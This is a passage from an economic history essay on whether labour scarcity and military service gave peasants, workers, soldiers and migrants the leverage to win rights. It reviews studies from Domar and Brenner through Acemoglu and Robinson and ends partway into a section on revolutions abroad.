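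Russia was Domar's main case. From the late fifteenth century Moscow fought long wars against Poland-Lithuania, Sweden and the Crimean Tatars, and could not pay for its army out of taxes. It gave its soldiers land instead and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. Then the conquest of the Volga, which began in 1552, opened up better soil, and peasants left central Russia in large numbers.

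For a time, landowners competed for the peasants who remained. The great magnates offered them privileges and protection and usually outbid the soldiers, so they wanted peasants to stay free to move. But the magnates lost much of their power under Ivan the Terrible and in the civil wars of the early seventeenth century, and peasants lost these competing employers. The government needed its soldiers and wanted taxpayers to stay where it could find them, so it restricted peasants' movement and finally banned it. Villages also objected to departures, because they owed their taxes jointly and each family that left increased the burden on the rest.

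In Tilly's account of western Europe, rulers bargained with their people to pay for war. The Russian government faced the same cost but responded by restricting its people's movement.

Domar argued that free land leads to serfdom only if the government is willing to bind the peasants. Otherwise it leads to a country of family farms. His argument does not explain which a government will choose, and he admitted that it was of little help with England, where labour was scarce after the plague but serfdom did not return. He guessed that English landowners had conflicting interests. Those who had lost most of their peasants gained from free movement because they could attract peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted to stop it. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* reworks the argument as a mathematical model in which the outcome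 also depends on farming technology and on who owned the land to begin with.

### Did scarcity matter at all?

Domar's prediction was the opposite of what many historians believed about the west. The economic historian Michael Postan had argued that English peasants gained because the plague left them empty farms and town workshops to go to. In 1976 the historian Robert Brenner rejected both views. He argued that scarcity could not explain why serfdom had declined in some countries and intensified in others, since labour had become scarce across the continent, and that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome.

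Brenner emphasized village organization. In western Germany, villagers had long managed common fields together and won rights from their lords by acting collectively. Villages east of the river Elbe were newer, lords had often directed their settlement, and their people had less experience of collective resistance. The state also mattered. The French crown relied partly on taxes from peasants, so it had a reason to protect their holdings from lords who wanted income from the same peasants.

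Labour scarcity was followed by freedom for some workers and bondage for others, so it cannot alone explain either outcome, but it may still have an effect. Klein and colleagues defend Domar on this ground. They compared villages within Bohemia in 1757, where all landlords operated under the same institutions, because differences in laws and politics between countries can hide the effect of scarcity. Klein and Ogilvie's version of *Was Domar Right?* covered 11,349 of these villages.

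In most countries such a comparison would mislead because people move to where land is plentiful, but Bohemian serfs could rarely do so. They needed their landlord's consent even to move to another village on the same estate, and the state required landlords to return each other's runaways. Serf communities also reported illegal departures, because those who stayed had to take on the missing family's burdens.

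Klein and colleagues found that landlords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per worker. The effect was moderate, but it was much larger when they also counted the work of the animals serfs had to bring, and it weakened as land per worker rose. This is good evidence for Domar's claim, but only for places where workers can hardly leave, whereas Postan's claim was about peasants who could leave.

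### Plague deaths and German politics

Gingerich and Vogler suggest that whether a labour shortage frees or binds workers depends on how severe it is. Landowners can hold wages down only if they agree not to hire each other's peasants. After a mild outbreak, each landowner gains little by breaking the agreement and can afford to guard the remaining peasants. After a severe one, a landowner may need a few extra workers to get the harvest in, so landowners break the agreement and peasants go to whoever offers the most.

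They tested this on German-speaking central Europe, where death rates varied greatly. Bremen lost between half and two-thirds of its people, but Nuremberg lost only about a tenth. For each place they calculated a score from all the recorded outbreaks:

Score = sum of [death rate × (1 − distance)ᵏ]

Distance runs from 0 to 1, and a higher k makes distant outbreaks count for less. With k at 3, an outbreak that killed half a town's people adds 0.36 to the score of a place at a distance of 0.1, but only 0.06 at a distance of 0.5. Nearby places matter because, if they had escaped, their workers could soon move into a town that had lost half its people.

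Gingerich and Vogler then compared places with similar terrain, medieval towns and access to trade. Districts with higher scores had more equal landholding in the late nineteenth century. In 1871 they also gave fewer votes to the Conservative Party, which defended the landed elite and rejected popular democracy. The party's vote share was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the score. Harder-hit areas also gave the Nazis fewer votes in 1930 and July 1932. Between 1300 and 1500, towns in these areas were more likely to introduce elections for mayors or councils, though usually only men with property could vote.

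Plague deaths were heaviest in the west and southwest and lightest in the east, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other regional differences. The main analysis does not control for religion, for example, and Catholic areas, most of them in the west and south, were much less likely to vote for the Nazis. The Conservative Party averaged more than 10% of the vote in only 27 of 67 administrative districts, so its results partly reflect where it was organized. Gingerich and Vogler reply that the party was weak elsewhere because it depended on large estates and deferential voters. The town elections are better evidence because fewer centuries separate them from the plague, which leaves less time for something else to have caused the difference.

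*Political Competition and Economic Divergence* also finds that local self-government advanced after the plague in the west but not in the east, even among otherwise similar cities along historic borders. Neighbouring cities are nearly the same distance from every outbreak, so they should have similar scores, and the plague is unlikely to explain why they diverged. Differences in who ruled them are a more likely explanation, as Brenner would have expected.

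But Gingerich and Vogler's data also weaken Brenner's case, which treats east and west as having had different outcomes after the same shock. The shock was probably not the same, because many towns in eastern Germany escaped the plague almost entirely. Landlords there may have been short of labour because the region was thinly settled, but they did not experience the same sudden loss as landlords in the west.

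### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a mathematical model in which both Domar and Postan can be right. An employer offers a worker terms and at the same time decides how much to spend on coercion, such as hiring armed guards, confiscating identity papers or influencing the courts. A worker who refuses gets u − g, where u is what the worker could earn elsewhere (the *exit option*) and g is the harm the employer can inflict on someone who leaves.

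Coercion lets an employer pay less. The employer pays only when the work succeeds, and harder work succeeds more often. If a threat lets the employer cut each payment by 10, the employer saves an average of 9 on a worker who succeeds nine times in ten, but only 5 on one who succeeds half the time. Employers who want more effort therefore find coercion more profitable. How much effort they want depends on the gap between the value of what the worker produces and the value of the worker's exit option.

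Scarcity affects both sides of that gap. It makes produce more expensive, which raises the value of the worker's output and encourages coercion, as Domar expected. But it also improves the pay and land available elsewhere, which discourages coercion, as Postan expected. The result depends on which changes more, as these invented figures illustrate.

| | Value of output | Exit option | Gap | Coercion |
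|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 60 | 40 | 20 | Moderate |
| Shortage, with growing towns nearby | 80 | 70 | 10 | Lower |
| Shortage, with grain exports and few towns | 90 | 50 | 40 | Higher |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think western Europe after the Black Death resembled the second row and eastern Europe the third. Populations in the east fell while western Europe was buying large amounts of eastern grain, and the east had few towns to which peasants could escape. This explanation is plausible but untested. Klein and colleagues point out that the data needed to compare the two effects across countries have not survived.

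In the model, a coerced worker is worse off with a more productive employer, because that employer has more to gain from coercion. Coerced workers also have a reason to avoid learning skills useful only to their present employer, or even to sabotage the employer's equipment. Better options elsewhere help them both directly and by leading the employer to threaten less harm. If the pay available elsewhere rises by 10 and the employer responds by reducing the threatened harm by 4, the worker gains 14.

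The model leaves out two things that were important in Russia and England. Its employers do not compete for workers, so it cannot account for magnates who poached peasants from soldiers. It also takes the cost of coercion as given, although that cost depends heavily on whether courts and governments help employers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky say a full account would have to explain the politics of coercion, which was Brenner's subject.

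### Rising demand for British workers

Industrial Britain is a test of what happens when employers need workers more but the law makes it hard for workers to leave. Until 1875, employers could have workers criminally prosecuted for leaving before their contracts ended, and courts could imprison them. Stanziani, in *The Persistent Servant*, notes that these laws closely resembled those on runaway slaves and indentured servants in the American colonies. The British laws originated in the Statute of Labourers, which applied mainly to farm work, and later acts extended criminal penalties to the new industries.

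Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, studied what employers did when business improved. They used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal, which affected some counties much more than others because of what each county produced. When the price of iron rose, ironmasters wanted more labour and workers could get better offers from rival firms. Prosecutions increased in the counties where demand for labour had risen. If employers' need for workers were enough to give workers leverage, employers should have raised pay to keep them instead.

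After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions. They also responded more strongly to changes in the demand for labour. Employers' need for labour had led to prosecutions while workers could not easily leave, and it led to higher pay once they could. The repeal came eight years after many urban working men won the vote, so political influence may have helped them gain this economic leverage.

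Naidu and Yuchtman regard the old system as only partly exploitative. Because the law held workers to their promise to stay in good times, employers could offer them lower but steadier wages in return. Some workers may have preferred that bargain, but the threat of prison still let employers stop workers from taking better offers when their labour was most valuable. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues reproduced all of the study's regression tables in a *Robustness Report*. This confirms the study's calculations but not its interpretation.

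### Emigration from Sweden

More than a million Swedes moved to the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Their departure could have weakened political opposition at home by removing the people most likely to protest. It could also have strengthened the position of those who stayed, by making labour scarcer and giving them relatives abroad who could help them find work.

Karadja and Prawitz (2019), in *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, tried to find out which effect was larger. Poverty or a harsh employer might cause both emigration and unrest, so they could not just compare places with high and low emigration. Instead, they estimated the political effects of the part of emigration predicted by combining the severe frosts that set off the first wave of departures with the cost of travelling to a port. A frost damages harvests wherever it strikes, but it should lead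 to more emigration where the port is easier to reach. Early differences between places could then grow for decades, because emigrants often followed people they knew.

They found that emigration increased membership in the labour movement, participation in strikes and voting. It also increased local welfare spending, which is evidence that governments as well as employers responded. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that the chance of a job in America strengthened workers' negotiating position, so more of them were willing to risk organizing. The data do not show that this was the reason. Emigrants' letters, for example, may also have brought home new political ideas.

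The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes the results. In *Exit, Voice and Political Change* (2022), a comment on the study, he argues that frosts and access to ports could be linked to politics in ways other than emigration to America. For instance, people moved within Sweden, and the original study did not control for this. According to the published comment's abstract, in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), the findings do not hold up with appropriate control variables, valid statistical inference or a better measure of emigration. These objections are serious, so the Swedish case is weaker evidence for the value of exit than the change in British wages after 1875.

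### Enslaved people and Gulf migrant workers

Slavery is the clearest case of those in power needing people but not serving them. Domar thought that the American South fitted his hypothesis with "embarrassing simplicity", because it had vast areas of fertile land, valuable crops and too few people to grow them. When Eli Whitney's cotton gin made it much faster to separate cotton fibre from seeds, enslaved workers' labour became more valuable. Slavery became more profitable and planters defended it zealously, but the lives of enslaved people did not improve as a result.

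Free workers might have produced more, but an owner would gain by freeing workers only if their extra output exceeded their extra pay. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and costs 60 in wages, while an enslaved worker produces 80 and costs 30 to keep. The owner makes 40 from the free worker and 50 from the enslaved one, so he would lose by ending slavery even though the country as a whole would produce more.

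Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also predicts that a slave market makes enslaved people worse off. The owners who can profit most from a person's labour will pay the highest price, and they also have the most to gain from coercion.

Migrant workers in the Gulf also do work that the economy needs and have few rights, although they are not slaves and most go there voluntarily because the pay is better than at home. Foreigners make up the great majority of private-sector workers in the Gulf monarchies, and construction, shops and domestic service would largely stop without them. They cannot vote, rarely have any route to citizenship and risk deportation if they strike. Citizens receive generous public services, although their governments depend much less on their work.

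The traditional sponsorship system, *kafala*, ties a migrant's right to live in the country to one employer. Workers have often needed that employer's permission to change jobs, and in some places even to leave the country. Many employers have also kept workers' passports. Several Gulf governments have relaxed these rules, and one of the reforms shows how much the rules affected pay.

From 2011 the United Arab Emirates let many migrants change employers without permission once their contract had ended. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2016), in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, found that the reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country. Employers had to pay more to keep them because other employers could now hire them, not because the economy suddenly needed them more. However, firms recruited fewer new migrants and paid them less, so some of the gain came at the expense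 of people who had not yet arrived.

Freedom to change jobs would give migrants less leverage than the size of their contribution suggests. The Gulf economies need migrants as a group, but recruiters can replace any one of them from a very large pool of people in South Asia and Africa. To use their collective importance, migrants would have to strike, and the threat of deportation makes that very risky.

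### What turns need into leverage

Being needed helps people who can refuse or leave, but it gives employers and rulers a stronger reason to keep the rest where they are. The first premise of the leverage argument, that rulers respond to the people whose contribution they need, is therefore incomplete. A measure of how much a group contributes cannot predict even whether greater need for its work will make its members better or worse off.

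People can leave only if someone else will take them, so competition among the powerful matters as much as the law. Russian peasants kept their freedom of movement as long as magnates wanted to hire them, and British workers gained when rival firms made them offers. Employers can remove this advantage by agreeing not to compete, even if they need their workers just as much as before.

The state can also enforce such an agreement, and whether it does depends partly on which group it needs more. The tsars depended on peasants' work and taxes, but they depended more directly on the loyalty of the soldiers who lived off those peasants. This fits Wiens's model, in which a ruler serves whichever group's support is worth more. The soldiers wanted the state to bind the peasants because they relied on them. In France the crown had its own claim on peasants' income, so protecting them from their lords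 also protected its revenue.

Some workers have leverage even when it is hard for them to leave, because their employer cannot force them to work well. A guard can see whether someone is digging but cannot easily tell how carefully. Workers whose jobs require care or skill can therefore withhold effort without openly refusing to work, which makes punishment less useful against them. Bohemian landlords used serfs for unskilled tasks that were easy to monitor, and hired servants and labourers for work that required more skill or attention. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the economist Stefano Fenoaltea's research on galleys, which sometimes had free crews because the best arrangement of oars required skilled rowers.

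Peasants' leverage declined again when populations recovered. By the sixteenth century English real wages were falling, and peasants lost much of the income that scarcity had brought them. Many landowners replaced crops and tenants with sheep, which needed far fewer workers. Serfdom did not return, but this is weak evidence for the persistence version, in which people keep the rights they won when they had more leverage. According to Domar's argument, landlords with plenty of cheap labour had little reason to bring serfdom back.

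## Mass armies: whether soldiers were repaid with rights

A government can conscript soldiers, much as a landlord could bind peasants to the land, but it cannot easily make them fight well. Conscripts can hang back, surrender early or desert, so, like workers whose effort is hard to monitor, they may have some leverage even without a right to refuse.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that a society becomes more equal as the share of its population serving in the military, which he called the military participation ratio, rises, and less equal when a small group of specialists does the fighting. His examples included ancient China and the Roman Republic, where larger armies brought rights to more of the population.

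Rulers may make concessions to soldiers because they need them to fight hard, which gives soldiers leverage. They may also do so because soldiers have weapons and know how to use them, which makes a revolt more dangerous. Andreski's theory includes both explanations. According to History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought military organization shaped society mainly by determining who had "the ability to use violence". But he also wrote that a state fighting for survival has to win over ordinary people if it needs their willing cooperation.

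### Why rulers might pay soldiers in votes

An elite could promise conscripts pensions or land in return for fighting hard, but the soldiers know it may break its word once peace comes and it needs them less. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) built a mathematical model of when granting the vote would solve this problem. They assume that poorer voters will tax the rich to benefit themselves, and that the elite cannot take the vote back.

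The elite could also break a promise of votes, so timing matters, because another war is more likely soon after a war than after a long peace. In the invented figures below, the benefits that soldiers want would cost the elite a total of 100, counted from any date onwards. The losses are what the elite expects to lose in future wars if it breaks its promise and soldiers stop trying.

| Foreign threat | Expected loss soon after a war | Expected loss after a long peace | Elite's choice |
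|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 60 | 35 | Promise nothing |
| Moderate | 120 | 70 | Grant the vote |
| Grave | 240 | 140 | Pay benefits and keep power |

Under a moderate threat, the elite would start paying benefits after the war, because 100 is less than 120. It would stop once peace looked secure, because 100 is more than 70. Soldiers who foresee this will fight for the vote but not for benefits alone, because the elite has reason to grant the vote soon after the war and cannot later withdraw it. Under a grave threat, the elite would keep paying benefits even in a long peace, so it does not have to share power.

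Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany had a welfare state before it had democracy. Prussia, which later led German unification, had no natural borders. After Napoleon defeated it in 1806, it abolished serfdom and brought in conscription. Under Bismarck, Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. All men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but Prussia's elite kept control through the upper chamber and through a Prussian voting system that favoured the wealthy. Britain and the United States, which had the sea to protect them, extended the vote instead.

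The model is weak because nobody measured the threat separately from the outcomes the model is meant to explain. Germany's history also fits it poorly. In 1917, when the threat was extremely grave, the Kaiser promised Prussians an equal vote after the war, although the model predicts that he could have offered benefits alone. Ticchi and Vindigni also link the slow spread of democracy in Latin America to the region's lack of mass wars, but Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a stable democracy since.

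Survey evidence supports the model only in part. *Burden sharing* (2018) found that people are less willing to fight for their country where incomes are more unequal, which fits the model. But inequality reduced willingness more among the rich than among the poor, whereas the model depends on inequality making the poor less willing to fight.

### How railways made mass armies possible

Rulers needed far more soldiers in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than before, for reasons largely unrelated to how they treated their people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) gives figures on the armies of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table shows averages for years when those powers were at war.

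| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries armies grew, but their share of the population hardly changed. Soldiers could walk to a battlefield, but someone had to carry their supplies, so armies mostly lived off the land they crossed. An army of millions would soon have starved. Railways removed this limit, and France first used them on a large scale in war in 1859. After that, wartime armies were about two million men larger on average and included about two percentage points more of the population.

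Onorato and colleagues found no clear rise in army size across the great powers after 1789, although the mass army is usually dated to the French Revolution. France's levy of 1793 gave the rich few ways to avoid service, but Napoleon soon let them pay for substitutes again.

After 1970, the share of the population under arms fell by about as much as it had risen after 1859. Onorato and colleagues attribute the fall to missiles and other accurate long-range weapons, which made large armies less useful. This part of their evidence is weaker, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons could explain the fall about as well as cruise missiles do.

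Onorato and colleagues cite evidence that governments facing military threats tended to nationalize their railways, and that those that did then built less new track. This suggests that governments did not build railways mainly to prepare for war, so the link between track and army size is less likely to be misleading. Railways are therefore a fairly good outside shock to the need for soldiers. But they also came with factories, cities and trade unions, which could have won people rights even if armies had not grown.

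Rights may also have helped create mass armies. In the same data, democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers did, after allowing for income, railways and several other differences. A correlation between army size and democracy could therefore mean that citizens with a vote are easier to recruit, not that soldiers earned the vote by serving.

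### Taxes on the rich

Taxes offer the clearest evidence that mass armies changed what governments did. Before 1914, no country's top rate of income tax exceeded 10% and no inheritance tax exceeded 15%, according to Scheve in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs* (Stanford News). In advanced economies that mobilized for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920. In those that did not, it rose from 10% to 17%. Hemel's *Taxation as Compensation* takes these figures from Scheve and Stasavage's book *Taxing the Rich* (2016). The rise was 52 percentage points larger in the countries that mobilized.

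The gap was smaller in the Second World War, partly because rates were already high and partly because countries that did not mobilize also raised theirs steeply, so the case depends heavily on one war.

The extension of the vote does not explain the change. Top tax rates did not rise significantly in the ten years after countries gave all men the vote, and in 1900 they were lower on average in countries that had done so than in those that had not. Left-wing governments did not systematically bring large increases in peacetime either, as Scheve and Stasavage (2010) report in *The Conscription of Wealth*. War may still have raised taxes partly by helping the left win elections.

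In *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage (2015) think that war made a new fairness argument persuasive, that a state which conscripted poor men's lives should also conscript rich men's wealth. They quote a 1914 speech in which David Lloyd George, Britain's finance minister, said that men who could not volunteer would not "grudge a fair share of their possessions". Before the First World War, under 6% of the fairness arguments in Britain's parliamentary tax debates were that taxes should make up for other unfair treatment by the state. During the war, the share was 62%.

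Hemel points out that the sacrifice of young men would justify higher taxes on everyone who stayed at home, not only on the rich. The category of compensating arguments is also broad, including the claim that income tax should offset consumption taxes that fall hardest on the poor. Hemel suggests that ordinary people may have won because of a stronger bargaining position rather than a better argument. Armies needed huge numbers of young men, and the rich could not supply enough of them.

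Neither explanation easily accounts for what happened afterwards. The top US tax rate stayed above 90% for more than a decade after the Korean War ended in 1953, then fell to 70% as the country sent more troops to Vietnam. The United States kept conscription until 1973, so it still needed soldiers, and the bargaining account predicts that the rate would rise during the Vietnam War.

War also left governments with enormous debts, and a government that needs money may tax the rich because they have it. *The Costs of War* (Tchaouchev, 2025) tried to separate the effects of debt and sacrifice by comparing places within Britain, where the debt was the same for everyone. It matched the home addresses of more than 839,000 British war dead to parliamentary constituencies in England and Wales. For each extra percentage point of local conscripts who died, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage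 points of the vote in elections from 1918 to 1935. Members of parliament from places with more deaths were also more likely to vote for taxes that fell on the rich, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives.

These results suggest that sacrifice influenced tax policy separately from debt, though Tchaouchev does not rule out debt as another cause. They are not evidence of leverage, because the war was over, the dead could no longer withhold their service, and Britain had no reason to need future soldiers more from one constituency than from another of similar size. Bereaved communities influenced policy through elections, so their influence depended on having the vote. Grief did not always help the left. Tchaouchev cites research on Germany that found more support for the far right in places with more war deaths.

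Because of wartime inflation, the top tax rate also overstates how much the rich compensated everyone else. Governments chose to raise that rate from 4% to 63%, so inflation doesn't explain the increase. But when prices and wages rise and tax thresholds stay the same, people owe tax at higher rates without being any richer. Higher rates therefore reached further down the income scale than legislators had planned, and rising prices eroded the savings of the families that soldiers came from.

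*The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* compared 20 developed economies and found some evidence that mobilized countries raised taxes on the rich much less if the war had badly damaged their factories and other capital. Soldiers in those countries had sacrificed at least as much, but their governments wanted the rich to invest in rebuilding, as Wiens's model would lead us to expect.

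### War and the vote

Britain provides some of the best evidence that soldiers earned the vote. It mobilized 6.2 million men in the First World War, about 13% of its population. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to all adult men and many women, and the number of voters rose from 8 million to 21 million. The act tied the vote to service quite openly, letting men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21 and barring many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. The sociologist Michael Mann, whom Ticchi and Vindigni quote, wrote that "a bargain was struck, fairly explicitly".

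The pattern across Europe is less convincing than it first appears. Ticchi and Vindigni list countries that gave all adults the vote during or soon after a major war, including Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were all neutral in the First World War. They also cite the political scientist Sandra Halperin, who says Norway had universal and equal voting before the war began. The neutral countries had to keep armies ready, but they did not have millions of returning soldiers to repay.

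In other countries on the list, the old government fell before it could repay anyone. Austria and Germany extended the vote after defeat had brought down their monarchies, and Italy gave it to women after the fall of fascism. Ticchi and Vindigni accept that the threat of revolution probably helped to bring democracy to Germany, but suggest that the Kaiser might have kept his promise if Germany had won, which nobody can test. The better evidence comes from countries whose governments survived the war and then widened the vote, such as Britain and Canada, or Belgium and Italy, where all men gained it in 1919.

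Women's suffrage extends the argument from soldiers to everyone who kept a war economy going. In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson asked the US Senate to give women the vote as a war measure, saying, "We have made partners of the women in this war". Some campaigners tried to use their leverage directly, threatening to do less war work if women did not get the vote. American women gained a constitutional right to vote in 1920.

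Women's war work does not explain who got the vote and when. Britain's 1918 act excluded women under 30, including many who had worked in munitions factories. In France, which called up about 20% of its population, women filled many of the men's jobs but could not vote until the 1940s. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, without a mass war. The First World War probably brought the reform forward in countries with strong suffrage movements, and did much less where opponents controlled parliament.

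Mass war was not necessary for a large welfare state either. Many historians credit the shared experience of war for Britain's expansion of social insurance and creation of a national health service after the Second World War. But Sweden, which stayed neutral in both world wars, built one of the most generous welfare states in the world.

### Soldiers who got little in return

If mass service won political rights, those rights should have come early in countries that made all classes serve. According to Onorato and colleagues, the great powers that did this before 1900, apart from France with its short-lived levy, were Prussia in 1813, Austria in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874. All four were monarchies that gave ordinary people little control over government. Britain and the United States, where far more men could vote, did not make all classes serve until 1916 and 1917.

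Russia's soldiers did gain some rights. After losing the Crimean War in 1856, the tsar freed the serfs and later introduced mass conscription, much as Prussia had done after its defeat by Napoleon. But Russia had no elected national parliament until 1906, after another lost war and a revolution. In 1917 soldiers in the capital joined protests they had been ordered to put down, and the monarchy fell within days. This shows how much a ruler can lose when soldiers withdraw their service, though by then the tsar feared revolt most. The Soviet Union later conscripted millions without allowing competitive elections.

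Japan made all men liable for military service more than fifty years before it gave all men the vote in 1925. Women got the vote in 1945, under American occupation. Andreski could reply that Japan's military participation ratio was usually low because it trained only a minority of its young men in peacetime, but that argument does not apply to the Soviet Union.

Colonial troops are an even harder case, and Onorato and colleagues' data on army sizes leave them out. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919 Britain let a small minority of Indians vote for provincial councils with limited powers, but it also extended its wartime power to detain people without trial.

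France made a clearer bargain with the residents of four towns in Senegal. Blaise Diagne, their representative in the French parliament, won laws in 1915 and 1916 that made them serve on the same terms as French citizens and confirmed their citizenship. Most of France's West African recruits came from outside these towns and remained colonial subjects until 1946. The townspeople could already vote and had a representative to bargain for them, which may explain why their service earned them more rights.

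In *Rewarding Sacrifice*, Levy (2012) calls a group's ability to turn military service into civilian rights *convertibility*. Levy expects it to be higher when a large share of the population serves, when people feel threatened from abroad, and when they see citizenship as earned by service. It should also be higher when military and civilian organizations resemble each other and when service gives a group a shared identity. Autocrats, in this account, are more likely to favour loyal groups and reward soldiers directly with privileges than to bargain with the population over rights. Levy has not tested these hypotheses, but they help to explain why a high military participation ratio is not enough by itself to win rights.

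If military service earns citizenship, Black Americans had a strong claim to it, but they waited much longer than white soldiers. Almost 200,000 fought for the Union in the Civil War. General William Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot", and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment banned states from denying the vote because of race. Federal troops protected Black voters in the South until 1877. Southern states then drove most Black men out of elections through violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. Ticchi and Vindigni assume in their model that an elite cannot take back the vote, but local elites in the South did so within a generation.

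Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the First World War and about a million in the Second, nearly all in segregated units. Levy notes that the US military helped entrench their inferior position in society. After 1945 veterans were entitled to cheap home loans and help with college costs, but Southern officials and banks kept many Black veterans from using these benefits.

Black soldiers' service in the Second World War did have some effect. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that let only white people vote in the Democratic Party's primaries, which decided most Southern elections. Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* thought the real reason was the common sacrifice of wartime. But Congress passed the Voting Rights Act only in 1965, after another two decades of lawsuits and mass protest. The act let federal officials register Black voters whom Southern states had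 turned away.

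## Industrial workers, revolt and the extension of the vote

In 1918 an economic crisis in Sweden set off workers' protests for democracy, and by November the upper classes feared a revolution. The Conservatives, who had recently blocked full male suffrage, dropped their opposition. Sweden had been neutral in the war, so it had no returning soldiers to reward with the vote.

Industrial workers could pressure a government in two ways. They had economic leverage because they could stop factories, mines and railways by refusing to work. They also lived close together in cities, where a crowd could turn into an uprising. If they won the vote mainly because elites feared an uprising, their history does little to support the second premise of the leverage argument, that ordinary people won rights largely because rulers needed them.

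### Why a temporary threat can win a lasting vote

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) makes the best-known argument that elites extended the vote because they feared revolt. In its model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the elite and take its wealth, though doing so would destroy some of it. They are organized enough to try only in some years.

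In a year when the poor threaten to revolt, the elite can tax itself and hand out the money, or it can extend the vote. Handing out money is cheaper, because the elite can stop as soon as the threat passes. The poor know this, so if such years are rare, they expect to receive very little and will revolt unless they get something lasting, such as the vote, which lets them set taxes every year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that taxing the elite would give the poor 10 a year, and that they value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. The vote is worth 100 to them. A revolt is worth 60 after subtracting what it destroys. Payments made only under threat are worth 10 now, plus a share of the remaining 90 that depends on how often threats recur.

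| Chance of a threat in any later year | Value of payments under threat | Value of revolt | Value of the vote | Elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 60 | 100 | Extend the vote |
| 70% | 73 | 60 | 100 | Pay when threatened |

People who constantly threaten revolt therefore get money, while those who threaten it only occasionally get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance long before full democracy, while Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni explained the same German history by the threat of foreign war, so the German case is weak evidence for either theory.

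The prediction is less clear between these two cases. If the chance of a threat is 30%, payments alone are worth only 37. But if the poor expect to get the vote at the next threat, a payment now plus that prospect is worth about 83. They would accept the payment, and the elite could postpone the vote. But the elite could postpone it again at the next threat, so it would be unreasonable for the poor to expect the vote then. Acemoglu and Robinson later corrected their formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) discusses the correction.

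In the model, the poor are dangerous because they are numerous and sometimes organized, whether or not they are economically useful. Inequality makes them more dangerous because there is more to seize. The model also gives a reason for the persistence version of the link, since people demand the vote because they expect their power to fade. But it assumes the elite cannot take the vote back. In France, all men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848. A law of 1850 then took it from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

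Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with statements from the time. Earl Grey, the British prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But Grey was trying to persuade a parliament of landowners, so he would have had reason to talk about revolution whether or not he expected one.

### Riots and the Reform Act of 1832

Voters' behaviour is better evidence than politicians' speeches. Before 1832 at most 3% of English people could vote. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tested whether fear of revolution made these voters more willing to share power. In the Swing riots, from August 1830 to the spring of 1831, farm labourers across much of southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers.

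England held one general election just before the riots spread and another just after. The second was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs and a few Radicals supported and most Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of 244 constituencies. Each extra riot raised the reformers' share of a constituency's seats by about 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results, patronage and the local economy.

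Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect. The number of riots near a constituency also did not predict its result in 1830, before most of the riots happened, so they probably did not just break out in places that already favoured reform.

The size of the effect is less certain. The reformers' share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, and Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots. But the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which at 0.47 points each comes to 4.5 points, or about a third of the rise. Their estimates based on travel time from the village where the riots began were two to five times as large. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the difference arose because the method ignored how the effect varied between places and with the number of riots.

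The rioters did not get the vote. The 1832 act gave it mainly to better-off householders and tenants, raising the electorate to 4–6% of the population. The Whig government sent troops against the labourers. Fear seems to have led existing voters to share power with people they feared less, perhaps to keep those people from joining the radicals. This does not fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the vote goes to the people who threaten revolt.

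It does not fit the leverage argument well either. The labourers had little economic leverage, because they were poorly paid, many were unemployed, and machines were taking over some of their work. Their riots still helped to decide an election.

### Revolutions abroad

It is hard to measure how much an elite fears revolution at home. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) instead used revolutions in other countries, which could frighten an elite and encourage its opponents even if nothing had changed at home. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king promised reform as revolution spread across central Europe towards Copenhagen.

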